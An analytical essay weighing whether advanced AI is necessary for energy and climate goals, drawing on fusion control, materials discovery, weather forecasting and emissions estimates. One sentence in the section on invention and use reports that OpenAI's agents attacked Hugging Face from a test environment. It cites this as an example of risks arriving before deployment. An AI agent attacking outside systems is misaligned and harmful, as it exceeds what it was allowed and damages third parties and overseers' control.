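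The bottleneck formula assumes that physical steps take as long as before, but robots would speed up some of them. Robots could weld a pipe faster than people do, but they couldn't shorten the wait to see how a metal ages inside a reactor. Suppose a project is 40% thinking, 50% manual work and 10% unavoidable waiting. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast and robots do the manual work 10 times as fast, the project takes 0.004 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.154 of its former time, so it is about 6.5 times as fast. Without the robots it would be about 1.7 times as fast. Even if robots did the manual work instantly, the waiting would keep the project from being more than 10 times as fast.

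Building the robots also takes factories and materials. Genewein and colleagues argue that better AI likewise needs better chips, and that chip manufacturing can't speed up without limit. Other things that could delay superintelligence, they say, include a shortage of training data, the cost of ever larger computers, the difficulty of testing a system that is better than its testers, and deliberate slowdown. They think each might prove minor. But they warn that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could restore the climate to its pre-industrial state or build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that would collect most of its energy.

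### From invention to use

A design for a cheap reactor doesn't cut emissions until someone builds the reactor. This gap between invention and use is central to the view of AI that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself.

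In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation, and expects limits on speed at every stage. One example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors.

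The argument is strong for power stations and weaker for software, which a company can send to millions of customers in a day. It is also stronger for benefits than for risks. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from a test environment before any customer had used them. Charles Jones suggests that weak links may delay the benefits but bring the risks sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

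### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics has almost no physical steps, so *p* is close to 1 and the speed of a project depends almost entirely on the speed and quality of the thinking. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can learn quickly whether an attempt has worked. AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics, as we would expect if the theory is right.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

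In accounts collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts before it produced the proof. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Human expertise evidently still mattered for the hardest problem, but for many others people now only had to ask the question.

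Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day, but there is no equivalent test for a new reactor material. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and some of the programs that checked the steps have themselves been proved unable to accept a false step.

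Understanding the proof is taking longer than finding it did. Versions written out in ordinary mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years. So even in mathematics, AI sped up the search for a proof but left people with the slower work of understanding it. A regulator would be reluctant to license a reactor it didn't fully understand, even though people can use a theorem that way.

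The Riemann proof apparently contains new ideas, which is also some evidence against what Genewein and colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*, the possibility that AI trained on human work can't go far beyond human concepts. They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could have reasoned its way to general relativity. But the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so it doesn't show that AI could have managed without those foundations. Claude also didn't have to find its concepts in measurements of the physical world.

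### Reactors, grids and rockets

The results in mathematics are good evidence that AI can greatly speed up the thinking in an engineering project, but they don't show how much of the project is thinking. If a reactor takes three years of design and paperwork and seven years of construction and testing, doing the design and paperwork a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to about seven.

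A lack of ideas may not be the main problem for nuclear power. South Korea builds reactors much more cheaply than the United States, and Amodei himself says the technology works well but has been held back by regulation or misplaced fears. AI might write a license application in an afternoon, but the regulator would still have to read it and the neighbors would still have to accept the plant. Similarly, better software can get more out of existing power lines, but a new line needs land, permits and equipment.

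More intelligence would probably help more with rockets. Engineers learn a lot from failed test flights, and a better design could make some of those flights unnecessary, saving physical work as well as thinking. The same may be true of fusion, where each experimental machine is expensive and a good simulation could show which ones aren't worth building. But the simulation has to be accurate for conditions that few machines have ever produced.

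Whether a speed-up makes AI necessary depends on the deadline. Suppose people working without AI would finish a project in 2056, and suitable AI arrives in 2030, when 26 years of work remain. If AI makes that work 1.7 times as fast, the project ends in about 2045; if it makes it 17 times as fast, the project ends in 2031. AI would be necessary to meet a deadline of 2050, but helpful and not necessary for one of 2060. The smaller speed-up would not be enough to meet a deadline of 2040.

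## What AI has done for energy and climate technology so far

Engineers already use AI to control fusion experiments, search for battery materials, cool data centers and forecast hurricanes. The results help check estimates of how much AI could speed up such work. The significance of each result depends on the stage it has reached, because a controller that works in simulation may fail on a real machine. It also depends on the baseline, because a 40% saving may be small in absolute terms.

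### What a plasma controller does

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The most developed type of fusion machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel surrounded by magnets. The magnets hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, at more than 100 million °C. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools and can damage the machine.

The plasma controller is the program that prevents this. It reads magnetic sensors around the vessel, compares the plasma's position and shape with the operators' targets, and adjusts the voltages on the magnet coils up to thousands of times a second. Operators stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better, but this also makes it unstable. Any small vertical movement grows exponentially unless the coils push the plasma back.

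The standard method calculates a coil's voltage *u* from the error *e*, the distance between the plasma's target position and its actual one:

*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers have to tune the constants and usually need a separate loop for each quantity they control.

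Reinforcement learning replaces much of this tuning with trial and error. A neural network tries commands in a simulator, receives a score for how close the plasma comes to its targets, and gradually changes its behavior to score higher. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center ran such a network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. It commanded all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, held the plasma in several different shapes, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. A conventional controller started each discharge before the network took over.

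Two years later, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used neural networks to limit the risk of tearing instabilities at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a pattern that lets heat leak out, which can end the discharge. One network predicted the risk up to 300 milliseconds ahead. Another adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the risk within a set limit.

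### From demonstrations toward routine use

Most of the work since then has tried to make learned control practical. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a common framework that lets researchers plug different models into the machine's control system. In one of their five experiments with it, a model estimates the probability of a tearing instability. When the estimate passes 10%, one of the microwave sources that heat the plasma turns toward the place where the instability would form, and at 20% a second one follows. The models in the five experiments took 0.2 to 15 milliseconds to run.

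If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the framework carries out neither. It is also too slow to respond to sudden vertical movements, which can end a discharge in less than a millisecond.

Those movements are a serious problem on EXL-50U, a tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN. In one run of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement caused about three-quarters of those disruptions. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a learned controller to control the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, it typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimeters of its target. It was about as accurate as the conventional controller and drove the coils less hard, which is a real but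 modest gain. Showing that learned control makes disruptions rarer would require a comparison over many more discharges.

Learned controllers can also help plan experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues trained one controller to take a simulated plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak, from a small circle to its full operating shape. Planners normally have to retune a controller for every plan they try. In 1,024 simulated tests with different targets, the learned controller reached the right kind of shape 86% of the time and held it to the end 58% of the time. At the highest currents it held the shape only 28% of the time, although some of those targets may be physically impossible. Adishchev and colleagues list five tokamaks for which researchers have demonstrated learned magnetic control, in simulation or on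 the machine. Another controller, from *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), works from the raw magnetic signals without the usual step of reconstructing the plasma's shape.

Google DeepMind is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building the SPARC tokamak. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes their work on a fast plasma simulator, a search for the best operating settings, and a controller that could spread SPARC's intense exhaust heat along the wall. CFS can use the simulator to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts. A CFS manager says the simulator has saved "countless hours", which is encouraging but not a measurement, and Google is an investor in CFS. Antipov's *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд* (2026) reports that Nvidia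 has joined the two companies in building a digital twin of SPARC, a simulation that will learn from each pulse of the real machine.

SPARC has yet to run, so the work with Google DeepMind is still at the simulation stage. In October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that SPARC was due to be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. In August 2026, CFS's chief executive said that it was "about 80% complete", according to Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026).

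### Obstacles to fusion that control can't remove

The main doubt about SPARC was whether anyone could build its superconducting magnets, rather than whether its plasma could be controlled. Physicists raised this doubt when they reviewed the early plans, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on CFS's own blog. CFS tested its first large prototype magnet in 2021 and had tested 13 of the main production magnets by August 2026.

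SPARC's first goal is a *Q* above 1, where *Q* is the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. Only the National Ignition Facility in California has exceeded a *Q* of 1, using lasers instead of magnets. But *Q* doesn't account for losses elsewhere in a power plant. If the heating system delivers half of its electricity to the plasma as heat, supplying 100 megawatts of heating takes 200 megawatts of electricity. If turbines then turn 40% of all the heat that comes out into electricity, the plant would generate only 80 megawatts at a *Q* of 1 and would need a *Q* of 4 to break even. At a *Q* of 10, which SPARC's designers hope to exceed, the plant would have 240 megawatts left over, before running its pumps and cooling its magnets.

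A plant also has to make its own fuel. Most designs fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Deuterium is common in seawater, but tritium is radioactive and scarce. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Engineers therefore plan to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Because some neutrons escape, the blanket must also contain a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra ones.

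The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) rated the blanket, the inner wall and the exhaust system very low in technological readiness. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) still lists six main challenges: materials, plasma-facing parts, confinement, the fuel cycle, blankets and the engineering of a whole plant. Better plasma control would help with confinement and reduce wear on the wall, but it can't show how steel will hold up after years of neutron damage. AI may help researchers pick better alloys to test, but they will still have to irradiate them.

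### Millions of crystals and a few materials

AI has let researchers search for new materials on a far larger scale than they could without it. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal would be stable or would tend to break down into other compounds. They checked its candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations and reported 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which they considered the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

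Those 736 crystals are good evidence that GNoME's predictions are often right, but weaker evidence that it speeds up discovery, since other laboratories had made them without its help. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of predicted crystals and found little that was new, credible and useful all at once. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for any practical use.

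A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make materials that had been predicted computationally. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a model analyzed X-ray measurements of the products. In a paper published on the same day as GNoME's, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reexamined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound with the same elements arranged at random rather than in the regular pattern the prediction had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, accepted that a person could have analyzed the samples better but defended the work as a demonstration of what a laboratory can do on its own.

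The same difficulty came up in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers used it to design a crystal with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators made the crystal and measured 169, which is quite close. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound had been known for decades and was in the model's training data.

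AI has produced somewhat better results for batteries. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidate materials for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between its electrodes. They narrowed the list to 18 and made one that could use up to 70% less lithium than existing electrolytes. It worked in small prototypes, but that doesn't show that a battery made with it would last for years in a car. In 2024, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and their colleagues used a generative model to design about 120,000 porous crystals for carbon capture. Six of them absorbed carbon dioxide unusually well, but only in simulation.

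Predicting the outcome of slow tests may help more than proposing more candidates. In 2020, Peter Attia and colleagues used this approach to find ways of charging a battery quickly without wearing it out. A normal test cycles a battery until it fails, which takes weeks. Their model estimated a battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, and a second program used the estimates to choose the next experiments. They found good methods among 224 candidates in 16 days, whereas testing every candidate to failure would have taken more than 500 days. That 30-fold speed-up is a generous estimate, since a sensible experimenter would not have tested every candidate to failure, but the model still made each test much shorter.

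### Savings in operation

The most mature results come from running existing equipment, because software is easier to deploy than a new material. In 2016 Google reported that a DeepMind system had cut the energy used for cooling at one of its data centers by 40%. This reduced total overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, by 15%. Google's data centers at the time used about 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, so a 15% reduction at an average site would save about 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of its electricity. In a later trial at two ordinary commercial sites, Google DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane cut cooling energy by 9% and 13%.

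Forecasting can also make wind power more valuable, because grid operators pay more for electricity promised in advance. Google and DeepMind predicted the output of 700 megawatts of American wind farms 36 hours ahead and estimated in 2019 that this raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20%, compared with making no advance promises. A comparison with a good conventional forecast would have measured AI's contribution more fairly.

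Savings across a whole national grid have been harder to achieve. In 2017 Hassabis suggested that DeepMind might help Britain cut its energy use by 10% without new infrastructure. DeepMind's talks with National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, ended without a deal.

Satellites can find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, but people can't inspect every image, so the United Nations Environment Programme uses a neural network to search the images for plumes. In its first six months, the system made 457 detections in 22 countries, and 62 of them led to formal notices to governments or companies. Detection helps the climate only if someone repairs the leak, and few recipients act on the notices. In 2024 the agency reported that it had received replies to about 1% of its alerts, and a year later it reported 12%.

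### An extra day of warning

Weather forecasting is probably AI's clearest success in this field. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for how air and heat move between them. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. Training takes a lot of computing, but a ten-day forecast then takes about a minute on a single chip.

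eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* which found that Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its combined forecasts in 2026.

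When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head for Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One correct forecast could be luck, but Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says the model was already among the best at predicting storm paths and strength by the end of the 2025 season. The meteorologist Michael Lowry calls it the best-performing computer model "that we've ever seen".

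Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which to trust and how to blend them. They also examine live data from aircraft and satellites. The AI models depend on older, physics-based models, which helped produce the records used to train them.

An extra day of warning gives people more time to evacuate and utilities more time to position repair crews. This is adaptation, which reduces the harm from climate change but does not slow it.

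### Narrow systems did most of this

The table sorts some of these results by stage and by kind of AI.

| Use | Result and comparison | Stage | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical control on EXL-50U | As accurate as the usual controller, with less coil effort | Experimental machine | Narrow |
| Operating plans for SPARC | No comparison until the machine runs | Simulation | Mostly narrow |
| GNoME's crystals | 736 matched crystals made independently | Prediction | Narrow |
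| Fast battery charging | 16 days, against over 500 for exhaustive tests | Laboratory | Narrow |
| Data-center cooling | 40% less cooling energy than before, at one Google site | Commercial use | Narrow |
| Hurricane forecasts | One more day of useful warning than earlier models | Public service | Narrow |
| Scheduling Google's computers | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Commercial use | General |

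The last row comes from AlphaEvolve, in which Google's general-purpose Gemini models write programs, test them and improve the best ones. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, and Google reported in 2025 that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Google DeepMind also says AlphaEvolve could be used to search for SPARC's operating settings, which is why the SPARC row is only "mostly" narrow.

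The narrow systems can be very small. On DIII-D, the tool that Rothstein and colleagues often used to convert neural networks for the control system could handle files of only about 3 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. A controller that has to respond within a millisecond can't use a giant language model. If AGI helps fusion, it would probably do so by designing controllers like these, or better reactors, rather than by steering the plasma itself.

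This record supports the claim that AI helps energy and climate work. It gives little support to the claim that advanced AI is necessary, but it doesn't rule that out. General models capable of long research projects are very new, and materials and reactors take years to test, so even a large contribution from these models might not be visible yet. Someone who expects advanced AI to transform energy research could add that narrow systems need experts to choose the problem, collect the data and define success, and that advanced AI might do all three.

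### From the laboratory to the grid

The SPARC fusion experiment has no turbines, so it will not produce electricity even if it succeeds. CFS plans to follow it with ARC, a power plant. The federal roadmap projects that the first private plants will begin nuclear operation in five to ten years, Utility Dive reports. It projects that large public facilities will test blankets and materials in the same period, so companies may have to design their first plants before the best test results arrive. ASME's *DOE Roadmap Signals New Phase in Fusion Energy Development* adds that fusion will need factories, infrastructure and trained workers as well as solutions to its engineering problems.

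Scaling up fusion would also be daunting. CFS expects its first ARC plant to supply about 400 megawatts. If it ran 90% of the time, it would generate about 3 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.01% of the world's electricity. Supplying a tenth of today's electricity would take about a thousand such plants, each with its own site, magnets, blanket and grid connection.

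## Emissions scenarios with AI and without it

Researchers use scenarios to estimate how much AI could change the world's emissions, since individual examples, such as a better hurricane forecast or a more efficient cooling system, don't show the overall effect. They choose assumptions about technology and policy, calculate the resulting emissions, then change an assumption and calculate again. AI would be necessary for a climate goal if the world reached it only in the scenarios with AI, and at most helpful if the world also reached it without AI.

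Any reduction in emissions from using AI has to be compared with total human emissions. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that people will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2026, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels.

### How much AI could save

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions in just three sectors by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035.

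They rated clean products, such as electric cars and substitutes for meat, on five-grade scales for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. They drew an S-shaped curve from the history of similar products to convert any combination of grades into a market share. Then they decided which grades AI would improve by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. For power and cars, they also estimated how much more use people would get from the same equipment.

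| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More sharing, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

More than half of the upper total comes from food. To reach that total, the substitutes would have to become as cheap as ordinary meat and dairy in every category and win up to half the market within nine years. AI may well find proteins with a better taste and texture, but Stern and colleagues based the market shares on grades they chose, not on any observed effect of AI on sales.

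The figure for power also looks high. Weather and equipment limit what a wind farm can generate, so better grid management can recover only the electricity that grid operators would otherwise leave unused. If they leave 5% of the wind power unused, recovering all of it raises the delivered output by about 5%. A 20% gain is possible only where they leave a sixth of the output unused, or where AI also increases what the turbines generate.

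Even if this estimate is correct, the savings would close only 36% of the gap between government pledges and an ambitious emissions path in the three sectors. Stern and colleagues also expect AI to have a minimal effect on the number of solar and wind plants built, because both are already cheap and attractive.

*AI and climate change*, part of the 2025 report *Energy and AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives a smaller estimate for a different set of sectors. It estimates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035 by reducing energy use in industry, transport and buildings. The estimate is based on efficiency gains in particular uses and assumes that companies and households adopt these applications widely. For example, better control of heating and ventilation can save around 10% of a building's energy, better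 routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's, and a better fuel mix can save a little over 2% in cement production.

In Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the IEA estimates that AI could cut energy-related emissions by around 5%, which is far more than data centers emit but far less than is needed to address climate change. The agency adds that there is "no momentum" toward adoption on that scale, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035.

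The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, measures AI's potential in energy saved rather than emissions avoided. Well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers use. If each gigajoule saved avoided between 56 kilograms of CO2 (natural gas) and 95 kilograms (coal), the total would be 0.7–1.2 billion tonnes, somewhat less than the 2025 estimate. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills. More capable AI might help, since a system that can install and explain itself needs fewer specialists.

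The IEA leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring, and Stern and colleagues consider only current AI. People who expect much more from advanced AI can fairly say that these estimates are too low for it, but they need other evidence for how much it would reduce emissions.

### How much data centers add

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and those that specialize in AI used 50% more. The IEA expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. In its 2025 report, the agency estimated that coal supplied about 30% of their electricity, renewables 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear power 15%.

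Some American data center developers are building their own gas plants because grid connections take too long. The IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts of these plants could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. However, only about a fifth of the projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. If the plants ran 60% of the time and emitted 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would add about 35–65 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

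The growth has made it hard for companies to keep their climate promises. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use and emissions reached record highs in 2025, even though its data centers became more efficient and few technology companies have invested as much in clean energy.

AI's share of these emissions is uncertain. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi cites an estimate of 33–80 million tonnes of CO2 for 2025 (*The AI Climate Hoax*, 2026). The range is wide partly because companies don't publish how much of their electricity goes to AI.

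### A net sum for 2035

Emissions from electricity use equal the amount of electricity used multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per unit of electricity. In 2024 data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours and caused about 180 million tonnes of CO2 emissions, so the intensity was about 0.43 million tonnes per terawatt-hour, or 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

The IEA projects that data centers' electricity use will cause about 350 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035. Its 2025 report expected data centers to use about 1,200 TWh that year, which implies an intensity of 0.29 tonnes per MWh. The projection therefore relies on a much cleaner grid. At today's intensity, generating the same electricity would emit about 520 million tonnes.

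| Item in 2035 | Calculation | CO2 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1,200 TWh × 0.29 kg per kWh | +350 |
| AI applications | IEA estimate for widespread adoption | −1,400 |
| Net direct effect | | −1,050 |
| Economic growth from AI | 1–4% of about 28,000 | +280 to +1,120 |
| Net effect with growth | | −770 to +70 |

Counting only direct effects, AI would save far more emissions than data centers produce. The savings would offset the data centers' emissions even if the world achieved only a quarter of the adoption the IEA assumes. This comparison also attributes all data center activity to AI, including video streaming and file storage, but it omits the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

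Economic growth makes the result much less certain. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The table assumes that emissions rise by the same percentage, from the total of about 28 billion tonnes that the agency's 5% figure implies. This probably overstates the effect, because the IEA expects most of the growth in rich countries and in services, which use less energy. Growth also makes people better off, a benefit that emissions figures don't measure. Still, a 3% energy saving and a 1–4% increase in demand are too close for anyone to be sure that AI will reduce emissions overall.

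The estimates of data centers' emissions and of the emissions AI could save rest on different kinds of evidence. Electricity meters can record what a data center uses, and grid operators know roughly how much CO2 their power plants emit. But the 2025 total is still an estimate, because companies disclose so little, and the 2035 figure is a projection. Engineers have measured savings in some buildings and factories, but the IEA assumed how many others would follow. In 2035 people will be able to check the data centers' emissions, but they will still have to estimate the savings.

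### Rebound and oil

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people often use more of it and lose some of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If rebound cancelled 30% of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes, about 1 billion would remain. The agency warns that such effects could cancel the savings altogether, and gives the example of driverless cars, which could save fuel on each trip but draw passengers away from trains and buses. Stern and colleagues did not model rebound, but point out that it can also help, for instance if efficiency frees up energy for capturing carbon.

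AI is an example of use rising faster than efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If it fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity, those centers did the equivalent of 15 times as much work as in 2024. Some of that work was new, such as generating videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

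Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel, as Joshi notes. Stern and colleagues left out AI's effects on activities with high emissions, and the IEA lists detecting methane leaks from oil and gas operations among AI's benefits. Nobody seems to have a good figure for the extra extraction. If AI let companies produce 1% more oil, or about a million barrels a day, burning it would release nearly 160 million tonnes of CO2 a year, almost as much as all data centers caused in 2024. Total emissions would rise by less than that, because some of the extra oil would displace oil from other producers.

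### Joshi's criticism

Joshi examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, taken from eight sources published by Microsoft, Google, the IEA and Stern's group. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing. The IEA's claim that AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% came from a website with no named authors.

He also traced a claim that Google had repeated for years, that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. It came from a 2021 blog post by Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Brandt and Lesser, who said that enabling AI might be one of the most impactful climate actions, held senior posts at Google and Boston Consulting Group.

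Another of his examples is Google's report that its solar mapping tool helped its partners reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024. A reader can easily credit AI with too much here because, according to the footnotes, that figure is the whole benefit of the rooftop panels. To find the tool's contribution, Google would have had to estimate how many of those panels people would not have installed without it.

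Joshi's larger complaint is that companies use the benefits of one kind of AI to excuse the emissions of another. He classified 97% of the claims as about "traditional" AI, such as systems that forecast wind or analyze satellite images, and only 3% as about consumer chatbots. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot led to large, verified cuts in emissions. Yet he cites a Schneider Electric study projecting that generative AI, which produces text, images and video, will use 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

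The evidence for many of these claims is clearly weak, but the 97% proves less than it seems to. Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes, so a trivial saving counts as much as an enormous one. He also classed narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional. He collected his sources in 2025, before general models could do much of the work they do now. He accepts that some uses have achieved real, measured reductions, and disputes only that these are large enough to offset the harm from generative AI.

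If Joshi is right about where the savings come from, limits on advanced AI would do little harm to the climate. He quotes the computer scientist David Rolnick, who says of the two kinds of AI, "We can have the former without the latter".

### Clean energy without advanced AI

Clean energy became cheap well before today's AI existed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, found in its Sixth Assessment Report that between 2010 and 2019 unit costs fell by 85% for both solar power and lithium-ion batteries, and by 55% for wind power.

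Economists describe such falls with a *learning rate*, the fraction by which each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost, as it did for nuclear power until around 1970. If the cost is *C*₀ when people have produced *Q*₀ units, then after *Q* units it is

*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*), with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−*b*)

A learning rate of 20%, a common estimate for solar panels, corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. The world had installed roughly 40 gigawatts of solar panels by the end of 2010 and nearly 3,000 by the end of 2025, which is about 6.2 doublings. At 20% per doubling, the cost should have fallen by about 75%.

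It fell much further. The Energy Transitions Commission (ETC), a coalition of companies and experts, reports in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that the cost of solar modules has dropped by 20% a year since 2010. Over 15 years, that is a fall of about 96%, or roughly 40% per doubling. Some of the recent fall may reflect an excess of factories rather than lasting improvements. But people have repeatedly installed far more solar power than the IEA forecast, so scenarios without advanced AI may still be too pessimistic about solar.

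Advanced AI might raise the learning rate, but in this formula costs fall only as people build more panels.

The IPCC also estimated that existing measures costing $100 or less per tonne of emissions avoided could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of that cut would cost less than $20 per tonne. The world has mostly not taken these measures, and it is now too late to complete them by 2030, but the estimate shows that a lack of inventions was not the main obstacle.

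Reaching net zero, where people remove as much CO2 as they emit, is harder. In its 2021 roadmap, the IEA estimated that almost half of the emissions reductions needed in 2050 would come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. By its 2023 revision, the share had dropped to about 35%. Stern and colleagues cite the revision but give the older figure. The remaining technologies are largely for heavy industry and long-distance transport, and the case for AI is strongest here. However, most of them already exist as designs and need testing at full scale, the kind of work that more intelligence speeds up least.

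### What governments decide

The IEA's 2025 scenarios also show how much warming depends on policy. The current policies scenario, which includes only measures already in force, leads to almost 3°C of warming by 2100. The stated policies scenario adds measures that governments have firmly developed but not yet carried out, which lowers warming in 2100 by nearly half a degree, to about 2.5°C. The net zero scenario sets a goal of 1.5°C in 2100 and works out what the world would have to do to meet it, with warming peaking at about 1.65°C around 2050.

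The 2026 edition is similar. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century and that CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after peaking at 1.7°C and staying above 1.5°C for decades.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). AI can't be necessary for avoiding the breach if nobody can avoid it any longer. The IEA has a path for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 that doesn't require advanced AI, so in that sense advanced AI isn't necessary for the return either.

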